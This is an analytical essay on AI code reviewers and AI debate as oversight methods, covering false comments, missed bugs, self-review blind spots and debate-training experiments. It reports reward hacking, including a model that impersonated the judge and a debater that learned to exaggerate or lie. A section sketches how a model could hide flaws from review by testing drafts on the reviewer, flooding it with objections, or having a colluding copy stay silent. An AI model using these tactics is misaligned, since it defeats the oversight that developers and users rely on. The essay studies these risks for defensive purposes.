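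There seem to be no controlled experiments on how often people accept false comments from current models, so the rate is uncertain. People who worked with CriticGPT reported more hallucinated bugs than people working alone, but that was in 2024. The closest recent evidence is *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One scientist said an AI reviewer "seems to be correct here" about a missing check, but had not read all the code and could not rule out that the check was somewhere else. The warning about missing products was wrong for that reason. Several other comments were checked using Claude Code, according to the notes on them, so a second AI system did at least part of the checking. These remarks show how an expert could miss a false comment, but not how often that happens.

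False comments also make people distrust the true ones. A developer interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) described being flooded with false positives and missing real problems "because you start ignoring the feedback".

GitHub's remedy is to have several AI reviewers examine the same change independently and then filter what they report. 송 (2026), in *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다*, describes two ways of filtering. The cheaper one is a vote: the system groups reports of the same problem and publishes a comment only if enough reviewers made it. In the shop example, the result depends on how many votes a comment needs:

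| Votes needed | Comments published | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expiry time, old name, missing product | 67% | 100% |
| 2 | Expiry time, old name | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | Expiry time | 100% | 50% |

Two votes is the right threshold in this example, but nobody knows the right threshold for a new pull request in advance. The more expensive method gives all the reports to another AI reviewer, which can open files outside the change. Here, it would find the code that handles missing products and drop the false warning, however many reviewers had made it. Voting can't remove a false warning that enough reviewers share. The cheapest version of Copilot's reviewer, Lite, takes a vote among four copies of one model, and if that model misunderstands a library, all four may vote for the same false comment.

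*GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that comments from Balanced, a new version that uses three reviewers and a fourth to check them, pointed to real issues 75% of the time. This was more often than comments from the other versions did. A programmer who accepted every comment would still be wrong about one time in four.

### When no comment looks like approval

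When an AI reviewer makes no comment, the programmer can't tell whether there was no bug, the reviewer missed one, or it found one and left it out as too uncertain. Efforts to reduce false comments make this problem worse. OpenAI accepted lower recall in exchange for precision, and under GitHub's voting system, a real bug that only one reviewer finds can go unreported. Programmers who learn that the comments are usually right may also come to trust the absence of comments, although precision doesn't measure how many bugs a reviewer misses.

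Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk and warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety. In her talk, Trębacz said that OpenAI had already begun to see people rely on the reviewer to verify code. The company monitors how many issues still get through, and she did not consider them a prominent problem at that point.

To measure what reviewers miss, researchers need code with known problems. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) introduced GitHub's public benchmark of 219 proposed changes from open-source projects. Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes short notes, queried the benchmark's leaderboard on 11 October and reported that the top entry, Copilot's Balanced reviewer, caught 26% of the confirmed issues with a precision of 87.8%.

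If both percentages applied to the same 100 issues, the reviewer would make about 30 comments, of which 26 would be right and four wrong. A programmer who checked all 30 would correctly conclude that the comments were reliable, but would not learn from them that the reviewer had missed the other 74 issues.

GitHub's newer figures are much higher. According to Pogorelec, the company estimated in December 2026 that the rebuilt Balanced reviewer caught 61% of issues in its tests, Lite caught 57%, and Max, a new version with eight reviewers, caught 67%. The old and new figures probably count different issues, so the rise from 26% to 61% does not necessarily mean that the reviewer became twice as good in two months. Even by GitHub's newer estimate, Max, the most thorough version, misses a third of issues, at a median cost of $7.90 per review.

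Benchmarks can also overstate the ability of a reviewer that has seen the answers. In *Your AI code reviewer may have already seen the answers*, Harloff (2026) describes giving several leading models a file from Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure program used for security training. His team had removed the comments, but every model still named the project and the file. Harloff, a co-founder of the security company Dam Secure, therefore built a private test by putting 16 published vulnerabilities back into code as ordinary-looking pull requests. Sixteen models reviewed each pull request five times. The weakest model caught the bug in 32.5% of its reviews and the strongest in 77.5%. ReviewBench also uses public code, so its scores could be too high for the same reason.

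Harloff's company has an interest in the subject, but an academic-style experiment with published data points the same way. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested reviewers on patches, or proposed fixes, that AI agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 patches passed the tests of a standard benchmark. Stricter tests, corrected after the researchers rechecked the labels, classed 55 of them as wrong. Three Claude models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. They could read the whole program and write and run tests of their own. They still accepted many of the wrong patches:

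| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | At high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

The true rates may be lower. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stricter test may check for behaviour that the bug report didn't specify. If so, accepting those patches was reasonable. Without those 32, the experiment no longer shows that more effort helps.

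Taken at face value, the results can be used to estimate how often an approved patch is wrong. About one in six Django patches that pass the ordinary tests fail the stricter ones, so 600 such patches would include 100 wrong ones. At high effort, Opus would accept 45 of these. Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected about 9% of correct patches, and at that rate 455 of the 500 correct patches would be accepted. That makes 500 accepted patches in total, of which 45, or 9%, would be wrong. An approval would therefore lower the chance that a patch is wrong from 17% to 9%, which is useful but far from a guarantee.

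Checking the problems an AI reviewer flags protects against false comments but not missed bugs, which many teams pay less attention to. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, run by the publisher LeadDev and sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Of those surveyed, 74% said that a person always or usually verifies the problems an AI reviewer flags, but only 22% said their organisation tracks the defects that reach users.

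In the same survey, 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the intent of the code without understanding every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes tests. Reading for intent would catch a change that solves the wrong problem, but probably not the expiry time in the shop example, where the intent is obvious and the value is off by a factor of a thousand.

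One remedy is to rely on a clean review only where a missed bug would do little damage. Meta does this with RADAR, which Nagappan (2026) describes in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*. RADAR sorts code changes by who or what wrote them, estimates their risk with a separate model, and runs automatic checks and an AI review. Only changes that pass every stage go ahead automatically. Nagappan reports that RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000 of them. Meta later undid the merged changes a third as often as other changes, and they caused serious incidents a fiftieth as often. However, RADAR selects changes that look safe, so we would expect low rates even if the AI review contributed nothing.

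Deciding which changes need human review is also difficult. In the LeadDev survey, 68% said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that changes to payments, access rules or databases should go to an engineer responsible for that area, whoever wrote the code. CodeRabbit lets most of its own low-risk changes through without human review, but it records the defects each engineer introduces. If an engineer repeatedly skips review on risky changes, the company sends that engineer's changes to a human reviewer.

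### When one model writes and reviews

In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. Others may review it too, but this reliance makes shared blind spots a practical concern. If a model wrongly treats a library function's output as seconds, it may write code with that error and then miss the error when it reviews the code.

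Running the same reviewer again helps only with bugs it sometimes finds. According to 송, GitHub found that the benefit shrinks after the third run because the model rarely finds some bugs, however often it tries. Similarly, in Harloff's test, reviewers caught nine of the 16 bugs in 70% to 86% of attempts and four others in 0% to 9%, and no model found all the hard ones.

The most relevant data on self-review come from OpenAI's Codex. Its reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote by itself, and programmers made changes in response to 46% of those comments, nearly as often as for comments on human pull requests (53%). Trębacz and colleagues conclude that oversight is not being meaningfully weakened, and these figures give them some grounds for this. OpenAI also tried to train the reviewer to treat code the same way regardless of who wrote it.

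The difference of seven percentage points is hard to interpret, though. Codex and human programmers may handle different kinds of task. A person who asked Codex for a small script may also care less about a comment than someone who wrote the code by hand. Either could lower the 46% even if the reviewer judges Codex's code just as well.

More importantly, either percentage gives little information about shared blind spots. A bug that the model misses both when writing code and when reviewing it produces no comment, so it cannot affect the share of comments that lead to a change. If Codex wrote more such bugs, the 46% could stay the same or even rise.

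OpenAI's second test used problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. With little computing power, the new reviewer found fewer of these problems in Codex's code than in human code, and its recall on Codex's code fell faster as the computing budget shrank. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that model-written code may be harder to check. One possible reason is that Codex corrects its obvious mistakes before submitting the code and leaves the subtle ones. A blind spot shared by Codex and the reviewer could produce the same pattern. The test can't show which explanation is right because it left out any bugs the earlier reviewer missed.

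Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clean direct measurement and call their figures proxies. A better experiment would be to plant the same bugs in comparable programs written by people and by Codex, or to have experts search a random sample of Codex's code for problems that its reviewer missed. Both would be expensive, and planted bugs might not resemble Codex's own mistakes.

The obvious remedy is to use a reviewing model from another company. GitHub tested this on ReviewBench by comparing GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and combinations of the two, with a budget of $3 per review. The best arrangement with one model caught 61.3% of the critical bugs, and the best with both caught 66.2%, so using both reduced the number of missed critical bugs by about an eighth.

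Some of that gain may be luck. GitHub counts single-model arrangements among the possible mixtures, so the best mixture can never score lower than the best single-model arrangement, and choosing from more arrangements makes a lucky high score on 219 changes more likely. The test also shows that two model families notice different bugs in other people's projects, but it doesn't measure how much more often a model overlooks a bug it wrote itself.

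*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) distinguishes between reviewing an answer in a fresh conversation, without the reasoning that led to it, and reviewing it with a different model. The study cites earlier work in which models became less accurate when they tried to correct themselves within a conversation without outside feedback. A fresh conversation may therefore help even with the same model. The findings of two reviews by one model overlapped by only 52.2%, so a fair test of a second model has to compare its review with a second review by the first model.

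Different models also make many of the same mistakes. The same study cites an analysis of more than 350 models, largely on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options, they would agree 33% of the time if they picked at random among the wrong ones. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, which suggests that a second model may add less as models improve.

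One of Harloff's bugs shows the limit of mixing models. The code was meant to stop outsiders from using a server to reach private network addresses. It looked careful and contained the usual checks, but left one way around them. Each of the 16 models reviewed the code five times, and none of the 80 reviews mentioned the flaw. To find it, a reviewer would have had to work out how the checks behave on a real network, because the code showed no familiar signs of a problem. Running the code against a wide range of addresses might have exposed the flaw.

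### If the model were hiding flaws

Nearly all these figures concern accidental mistakes. A model trying to get a flaw past review would favour the kinds that reviewers usually miss, so a reviewer's average recall would be a poor measure of how well it protects against such flaws. The four bugs that Harloff's reviewers almost never caught would be a better guide than the nine they usually caught.

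A model could get flawed work past a reviewer more easily if it could test drafts on that reviewer first. Suppose a reviewer catches three out of four flawed versions of a program, and a model can test ten versions before it submits one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. The contractors who planted bugs for CriticGPT filtered in a similar way, but for a good purpose, when they kept the bugs it sometimes missed. Banning AI review of drafts would take away a tool that programmers use legitimately, but a record of every draft and review would at least show when a model had kept trying until the reviewer stopped objecting.

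Such a model would also benefit from false comments. It could write code that attracts many minor objections, which might take up the programmer's available time. It could also dismiss a true objection as another false alarm, which would sound plausible to anyone who had seen many of them. The critic could answer that defence in a debate, but in ordinary code review the programmer usually has to judge it alone.

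A critic would offer the least protection if it were a copy of the model that wrote the code. The writer could predict which flaws its copy tends to detect, and if both had the same aim, the copy might detect a flaw and not report it. Critics can already detect flaws that they fail to explain, but here the omission would be deliberate. OpenAI's comparison could not reveal this, because an unreported flaw looks the same in the data as correct code. A model from another company would be less likely to share the aim, though it could still miss the flaw.

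Direct evidence on deliberate deception is limited. Shen and colleagues cite one test in which a model tried to detect security patches built to deceive it and was right only 55.4% of the time on average. Trębacz and colleagues recommend using code review as one of several safeguards, along with monitoring a model's reasoning and actions. Monitoring might catch a model planning to hide a flaw even if the finished code shows no sign of it.

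## Why was critique adopted when full debate was not?

Developers probably adopted critique rather than full debate because a critique is useful to the person who reads it, while debate is useful only if it makes a model better in training. They already had code to review and wanted help with it. Debate training requires two models to learn against each other without either learning to fool the judge, and Google DeepMind reported success at this only in August 2026. AI companies have published little about why they chose one method over the other, so this explanation is an inference from what they built and reported.

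### Has any company trained a released model with debate?

No frontier developer appears to have said that it trains its models with full debate. Companies keep much of their training secret, so one could have done this without disclosing it. In June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 debate paper, told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast that he saw the leading companies' safety plans as a mixture of character training, "some version of scalable oversight" and a lot of monitoring. Scalable oversight could include debate, but he did not single it out.

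The closest public account is an experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The model solved a problem in one role, Alice, and criticised the solution in the other, Bob. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged eight times whether Alice's final answer was right. If six of the eight verdicts favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

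In a comparison run without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell, because she was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking). Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob as an opponent, this largely stopped. Accuracy rose more slowly but stayed near its peak:

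| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge after reading Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers. The stability probably matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

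The debate that produced these results consisted of an answer, one critique and a verdict, with no rebuttal. It therefore differed from a critique model mainly in giving the two sides opposed rewards and training them together. Adding a rebuttal gave no advantage with the normal judge. But when the researchers turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its response to fewer than fifty words, the judge and Alice both stayed most accurate in the version with a rebuttal. Replies may therefore help in training, even though they added nothing measurable when Elasky and colleagues tested models that had not learned to debate.

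### A task that already existed

A critique fits into work that people already do. CriticGPT's comments went into a form that raters already filled in, and an AI code reviewer's comments appear on a pull request that a colleague would have read anyway. Anthropic said it built its reviewer because the amount of code per engineer had grown by 200% in a year and reviews had become a bottleneck, a problem its customers also reported. A person still approves each change, so nobody had to redesign the process.

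Debate requires far more design choices than critique. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, a progress report on another experiment, lists some of them. One debater can propose an answer that both argue about, or each can propose an answer and they argue about which is better. Developers also have to choose the order of turns, what each debater sees and how the judge decides. The researchers suspect that many combinations of these choices would make training worse.

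Changing how a company trains its main model is also difficult. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the paper on its debate experiment, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that a single set of model weights has to satisfy perhaps 100 requirements, such as following instructions, running fast and speaking many languages. A change meant to improve one can unexpectedly damage others. Filters outside the model, he said, are much easier to update. His account suggests why a separate reviewer would be easier to introduce than a new training method, though he was not explaining why debate wasn't adopted.

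OpenAI's reviewer is a partial counterexample. The company trained its Codex model to review code as well as write it, so difficulty did not stop it from changing the weights when it wanted the product. Debate also doesn't always need a wholly new task, because some developers already use a model to score answers during training and could give that model a critique to read. The existing workflow therefore explains the spread of code review better than it explains why developers haven't added an opponent to their training.

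### What a debate costs

Suppose a model writes an answer, and then either a critic comments once or two debaters speak once each in three rounds. If each statement has 150 words and a person reads 200 words a minute, the costs are:

| | One critique | Three-round debate |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls for the answer | 1 | 1 |
| Model calls for the arguments | 1 | 6 |
| Words of argument to read | 150 | 900 |
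| Reading time | 45 seconds | 4.5 minutes |

The debate needs seven calls instead of two, and six times as much reading. However, counting calls may exaggerate how much more computation it needs. The longer of two protocols in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* has a proposal, a critique, a rebuttal and a final response from the critic. It takes six stages of text generation, because each debater also reasons privately before its first statement. Stopping after the critique would still take four stages, and the last two replies add little computation if the private reasoning is much longer than the statements.

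Cost is a weak explanation for why code review uses critique instead of debate, because companies already pay for more than a debate would require. Cloudflare may run seven critics on one change, and Anthropic's reviews cost even more. Human reading time would not have ruled out debate in RLHF either. Reading a three-round debate instead of a single critique for each of the roughly 33,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model would have taken about 2,000 more hours, or roughly one person's working year. Checking the claims would take longer than reading them, but this is also true of critiques.

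Debate's need for compute and memory is more of an obstacle in training. Kenton and colleagues used about half of each batch to train Bob and quartered the learning rate to keep the two roles stable, so debate needed more steps to reach its peak. They also warn that the roles may interfere with each other if they share one set of weights, while separate weights would double the memory required. Once training ends, the company keeps only Alice's first answer and discards the rest of the debate, whereas a code reviewer costs money every time it runs.

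### Training two opponents

A developer can train a critic much like any other model, by collecting scores for its critiques and rewarding the better ones. In debate, each player's task changes whenever the other improves, and one player may find an easy way to win.

In preliminary experiments with no limit on critique length, the critic, Bob, wrote longer and longer critiques, won on almost every problem and made Alice's training collapse. This happened because the judge favoured long critiques whether or not they were right. Kenton and colleagues solved the problem by penalising critiques above a limit of between 50 and 150 words. They think that without such restrictions, debaters will probably learn to fool the judge by default. A drawback of the limit is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

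Telling Bob to be honest did not help. In one version, his instructions were to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because his reward depended on Alice losing.

*Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes a stronger version of the same problem in a 30-billion-parameter model trained to debate mathematics problems before an 8-billion-parameter judge. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In the longer protocol, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution at first and then condemned it in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply.

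Even so, the proposer became more accurate. One possible reason is that training depends on differences in reward. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Correct solutions still receive four times as much reward on average, so training favours them. The researchers reported results from only one random seed and had put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for consultancy, so they called the results signs of life.

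Despite these difficulties, developers do accept complicated training when they expect enough from it. For example, DeepSeek trained a prover, a verifier and a meta-verifier to get better mathematical proofs. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues tried a simpler substitute for debate, replacing Bob with a fixed critic that did not learn alongside Alice. The results were no better than with the judge alone. If this holds more widely, developers can't get debate's protection against reward hacking just by adding a fixed critic to their training.

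Debate is also harder to measure than critique. Researchers can plant bugs and count how many a critic finds. A debater's win rate may stay at 50% because both players have stopped learning or because both are improving equally fast. To tell the difference, Kenton and colleagues had each debater, Alice and Bob, play against earlier and later versions of the other. This is inconvenient but possible, and researchers could also use planted flaws to test a judge after a debate. Easier measurement probably helped researchers develop critique, but the difficulty of measuring debate probably isn't why it stayed out of use.

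### A critic that people want to read

The best-supported explanation is that developers want the critiques themselves. A programmer who learns about a bug before release benefits immediately, even if the model never improves. Debate training helps the user only by improving the model's answers, and so far the measured gain in peak accuracy is two percentage points on mathematics.

The critic that debate produces would also make a poor product. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, compare Bob to a highly motivated lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible. Bob may even lie, since only the quality of Alice's first answer matters. In practice, it used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject solutions for supposedly catastrophic flaws. A programmer would soon switch off such a reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues write that "Safety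 requires adoption", and the Codex reviewer, by contrast, puts precision first for that reason.

OpenAI could release a critique model as a code reviewer, watch how programmers reacted and improve it. Debate could not come into use this way, because a model trained as a debater has no users. A company has to pay for the whole training method before anyone outside the laboratory benefits.

A related explanation is that people can ignore a bad comment, while a bad verdict in a debate becomes a reward and teaches the model something false. OpenAI's history fits this to some extent. Its code reviewer, whose comments programmers can dismiss, came into general use, but there is no public confirmation that it carried out its plan to show critiques to raters, whose mistakes would affect training. Two cases from one company are weak evidence, however, and DeepSeek and Moonshot both let models' judgements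 become rewards without a person checking each one. The danger of bad verdicts also can't explain why a developer would use an AI judge alone rather than with an opponent, particularly since the lone judge did worse in Google DeepMind's experiment.

### What debate needs before it can assure safety

Debate's supporters hope to show that a model is honest even when people can't check its work, which is a more ambitious goal than slightly better answers. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues set out what an argument for such honesty, called a safety case, would require. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, in a data centre with no outside connection. It might work on a question for 12 hours, replacing one to two weeks of human labour, and send back a paper. Buhl and colleagues examine in detail the risk that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data.

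The argument has four steps:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives correct answers, apart from a small share of errors.
3. Continued training during use keeps that share small.
4. So few errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions and 1% of them, or about ten, are bad. If sabotaging a paper takes fifty bad actions, the company has a comfortable margin, but if one is enough, the last step of the argument fails. Buhl and colleagues therefore limit the argument to settings where serious harm would take many bad actions.

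The first two steps depend on three conditions, the first of which is a guarantee that the model has properly explored its options. A model could avoid trying a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces it. For example, it might withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Its reward would level off, and the developers might conclude that it had learned to debate as well as it could. One idea is to estimate the reward the model should be able to reach by taking many answers from a trusted model and using the score of the best one. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to get a reliable guarantee and expected to need new methods of looking inside models.

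In a mild test related to this problem, Google DeepMind's experiment instructed Alice to give wrong answers. At first she often did, and sometimes wrote that she was supposed to give a wrong answer. Training then overrode the instruction, and her accuracy recovered to about the usual peak. But an instruction in a prompt is probably much easier to override than a learned aim that the model protects by holding back during training.

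The second condition is an answer to obfuscated arguments. Prover-estimator debate offers one for stable arguments, but a debater can still use a word in different senses in different parts of the argument. For example, an argument that a program is secure might use "secure" to mean "passes its tests" in one part and "resists attackers" in another. A judge who sees only one part would not notice. Cross-examination can expose this trick, but researchers have not yet combined it with prover-estimator debate.

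The third condition is good human input. Judges' random mistakes should average out over many debates, but training will reinforce any bias they share. People also can't judge every debate in a large training run, so a model would have to imitate their judgements, and it could add errors. Buhl and colleagues expected this condition to be among the hardest to meet.

Recent evidence suggests that replacing human judges with AI models is risky. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), researchers recorded judges' beliefs before each debate to separate the debate's effect from what the judges already knew. Debate helped human judges, especially those who were unsure at the start. Weaker AI judges showed no comparable gain in most settings, and the effect on them ranged from a significant improvement to a loss of accuracy. Debate may therefore work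 best with human judges, who are too slow to supply rewards for a large training run.

In a summary of their work, Buhl and colleagues write that debate would solve the problem of rewarding the right behaviour if all three conditions held. But they concluded that the overall argument was not strong with the techniques of the time. That conclusion explains why no company can yet point to debate training as proof that its model is safe. It doesn't explain why companies haven't used debate just to get more accurate rewards, since RLHF came into use without a comparable guarantee.

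### Can models learn the winning strategy?

A proof that honesty is the best strategy in a game does not show that training will find that strategy. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should therefore centre on learning. The classic result shows which answers a judge can verify with the help of ideal debaters, but not how to train a model to produce them.

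Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested this on prover-estimator debate. They used questions about long passages and started with two copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Each debate started from a claim such as "this answer is correct" and ended at a smaller claim that a stronger model could check.

The researchers trained the estimator to minimise the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). This score encourages honest probabilities. If 60% of a certain kind of claim are true, an estimator that always says 60% has an average score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. One that always says 90% scores 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33, which is worse. The researchers rewarded the prover for finding claims where the estimator was wrong and for reaching correct final answers.

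Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. In a sample debate, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator answered close to 50% each time. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. Training the largest for 120 rounds took four days.

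Guan and Hou conclude that the game's incentives do not match what gradient-based training, which adjusts a model's weights in small steps, can learn. They regard this mismatch as structural, not just a result of using small models. Their evidence doesn't establish this. The prover hardly changed, so the experiment shows that it failed to learn, not that the incentives led it to a bad strategy. They themselves list small models, limited computing power, short debates and unreliable rewards among the likely causes. They also did not include arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, which prover-estimator debate is meant to handle.

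Kenton and colleagues' much larger model did learn from a simpler form of debate. The two experiments differ in their models, tasks and rules, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Together they suggest that a capable model can learn to answer better with an opponent. Nobody has yet shown that it can learn the more elaborate form of debate that has the strongest theoretical guarantees.

### Would critique have spread anyway?

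Companies would probably have automated code review even if nobody had proposed debate. Anthropic said it built its reviewer because human reviewers were short of time, and Cloudflare and Atlassian built theirs to help their own engineers. The work on CriticGPT shaped OpenAI's reviewer, but GitHub arrived at a similar preference for precision by learning what programmers wanted. Research on oversight seems to have influenced how OpenAI built its reviewer more than whether such products would exist. It is disputed whether critique descends from debate or from recursive reward modelling, but the answer makes little difference here.

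Another possible explanation is that debate is still at an early stage and nobody has rejected it. Its purpose is to supervise systems whose work people can't judge, and for most of its history models were too weak to argue well or to need such supervision. In a progress update from autumn 2023, Anthropic described a plan to test debate first without training, then train debaters, and finally train judges and debaters together. Julian Michael said in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that once models are strong enough, "we really should be using debate for hard tasks". Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect companies to use current models to reward the next generation during training, and see debate as a way to make those rewards more accurate.

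The dates fit this reading, but they also fit the view that debate is too difficult to be worthwhile. Google DeepMind published its positive result in August 2026, so the lack of a released model by December is weak evidence either way. Tasks without an answer key, such as open-ended research, will be a more informative test. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training on such tasks with a small judge and using a more powerful judge, not involved in the training, to estimate whether the answers improved. If debate succeeds there at an acceptable cost and developers still train with lone judges several model generations later, it will be hard to attribute that to debate being new. If debate fails there, developers will have had a good reason to wait.

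A third reading is that critique spread because it was useful, so its popularity is little evidence about oversight. The published usage figures can't settle this, because they would look just as good for a tool that caught only ordinary bugs. Usefulness can still support oversight, since people are less likely to bypass a safeguard they find useful. To separate the two, researchers would have to measure how often reviewers catch flaws that a model has tried to hide. If a company kept a critic running purely to guard against sabotage by its own models, even where it found few ordinary bugs and slowed engineers down, that would also be evidence that the company valued it for oversight.
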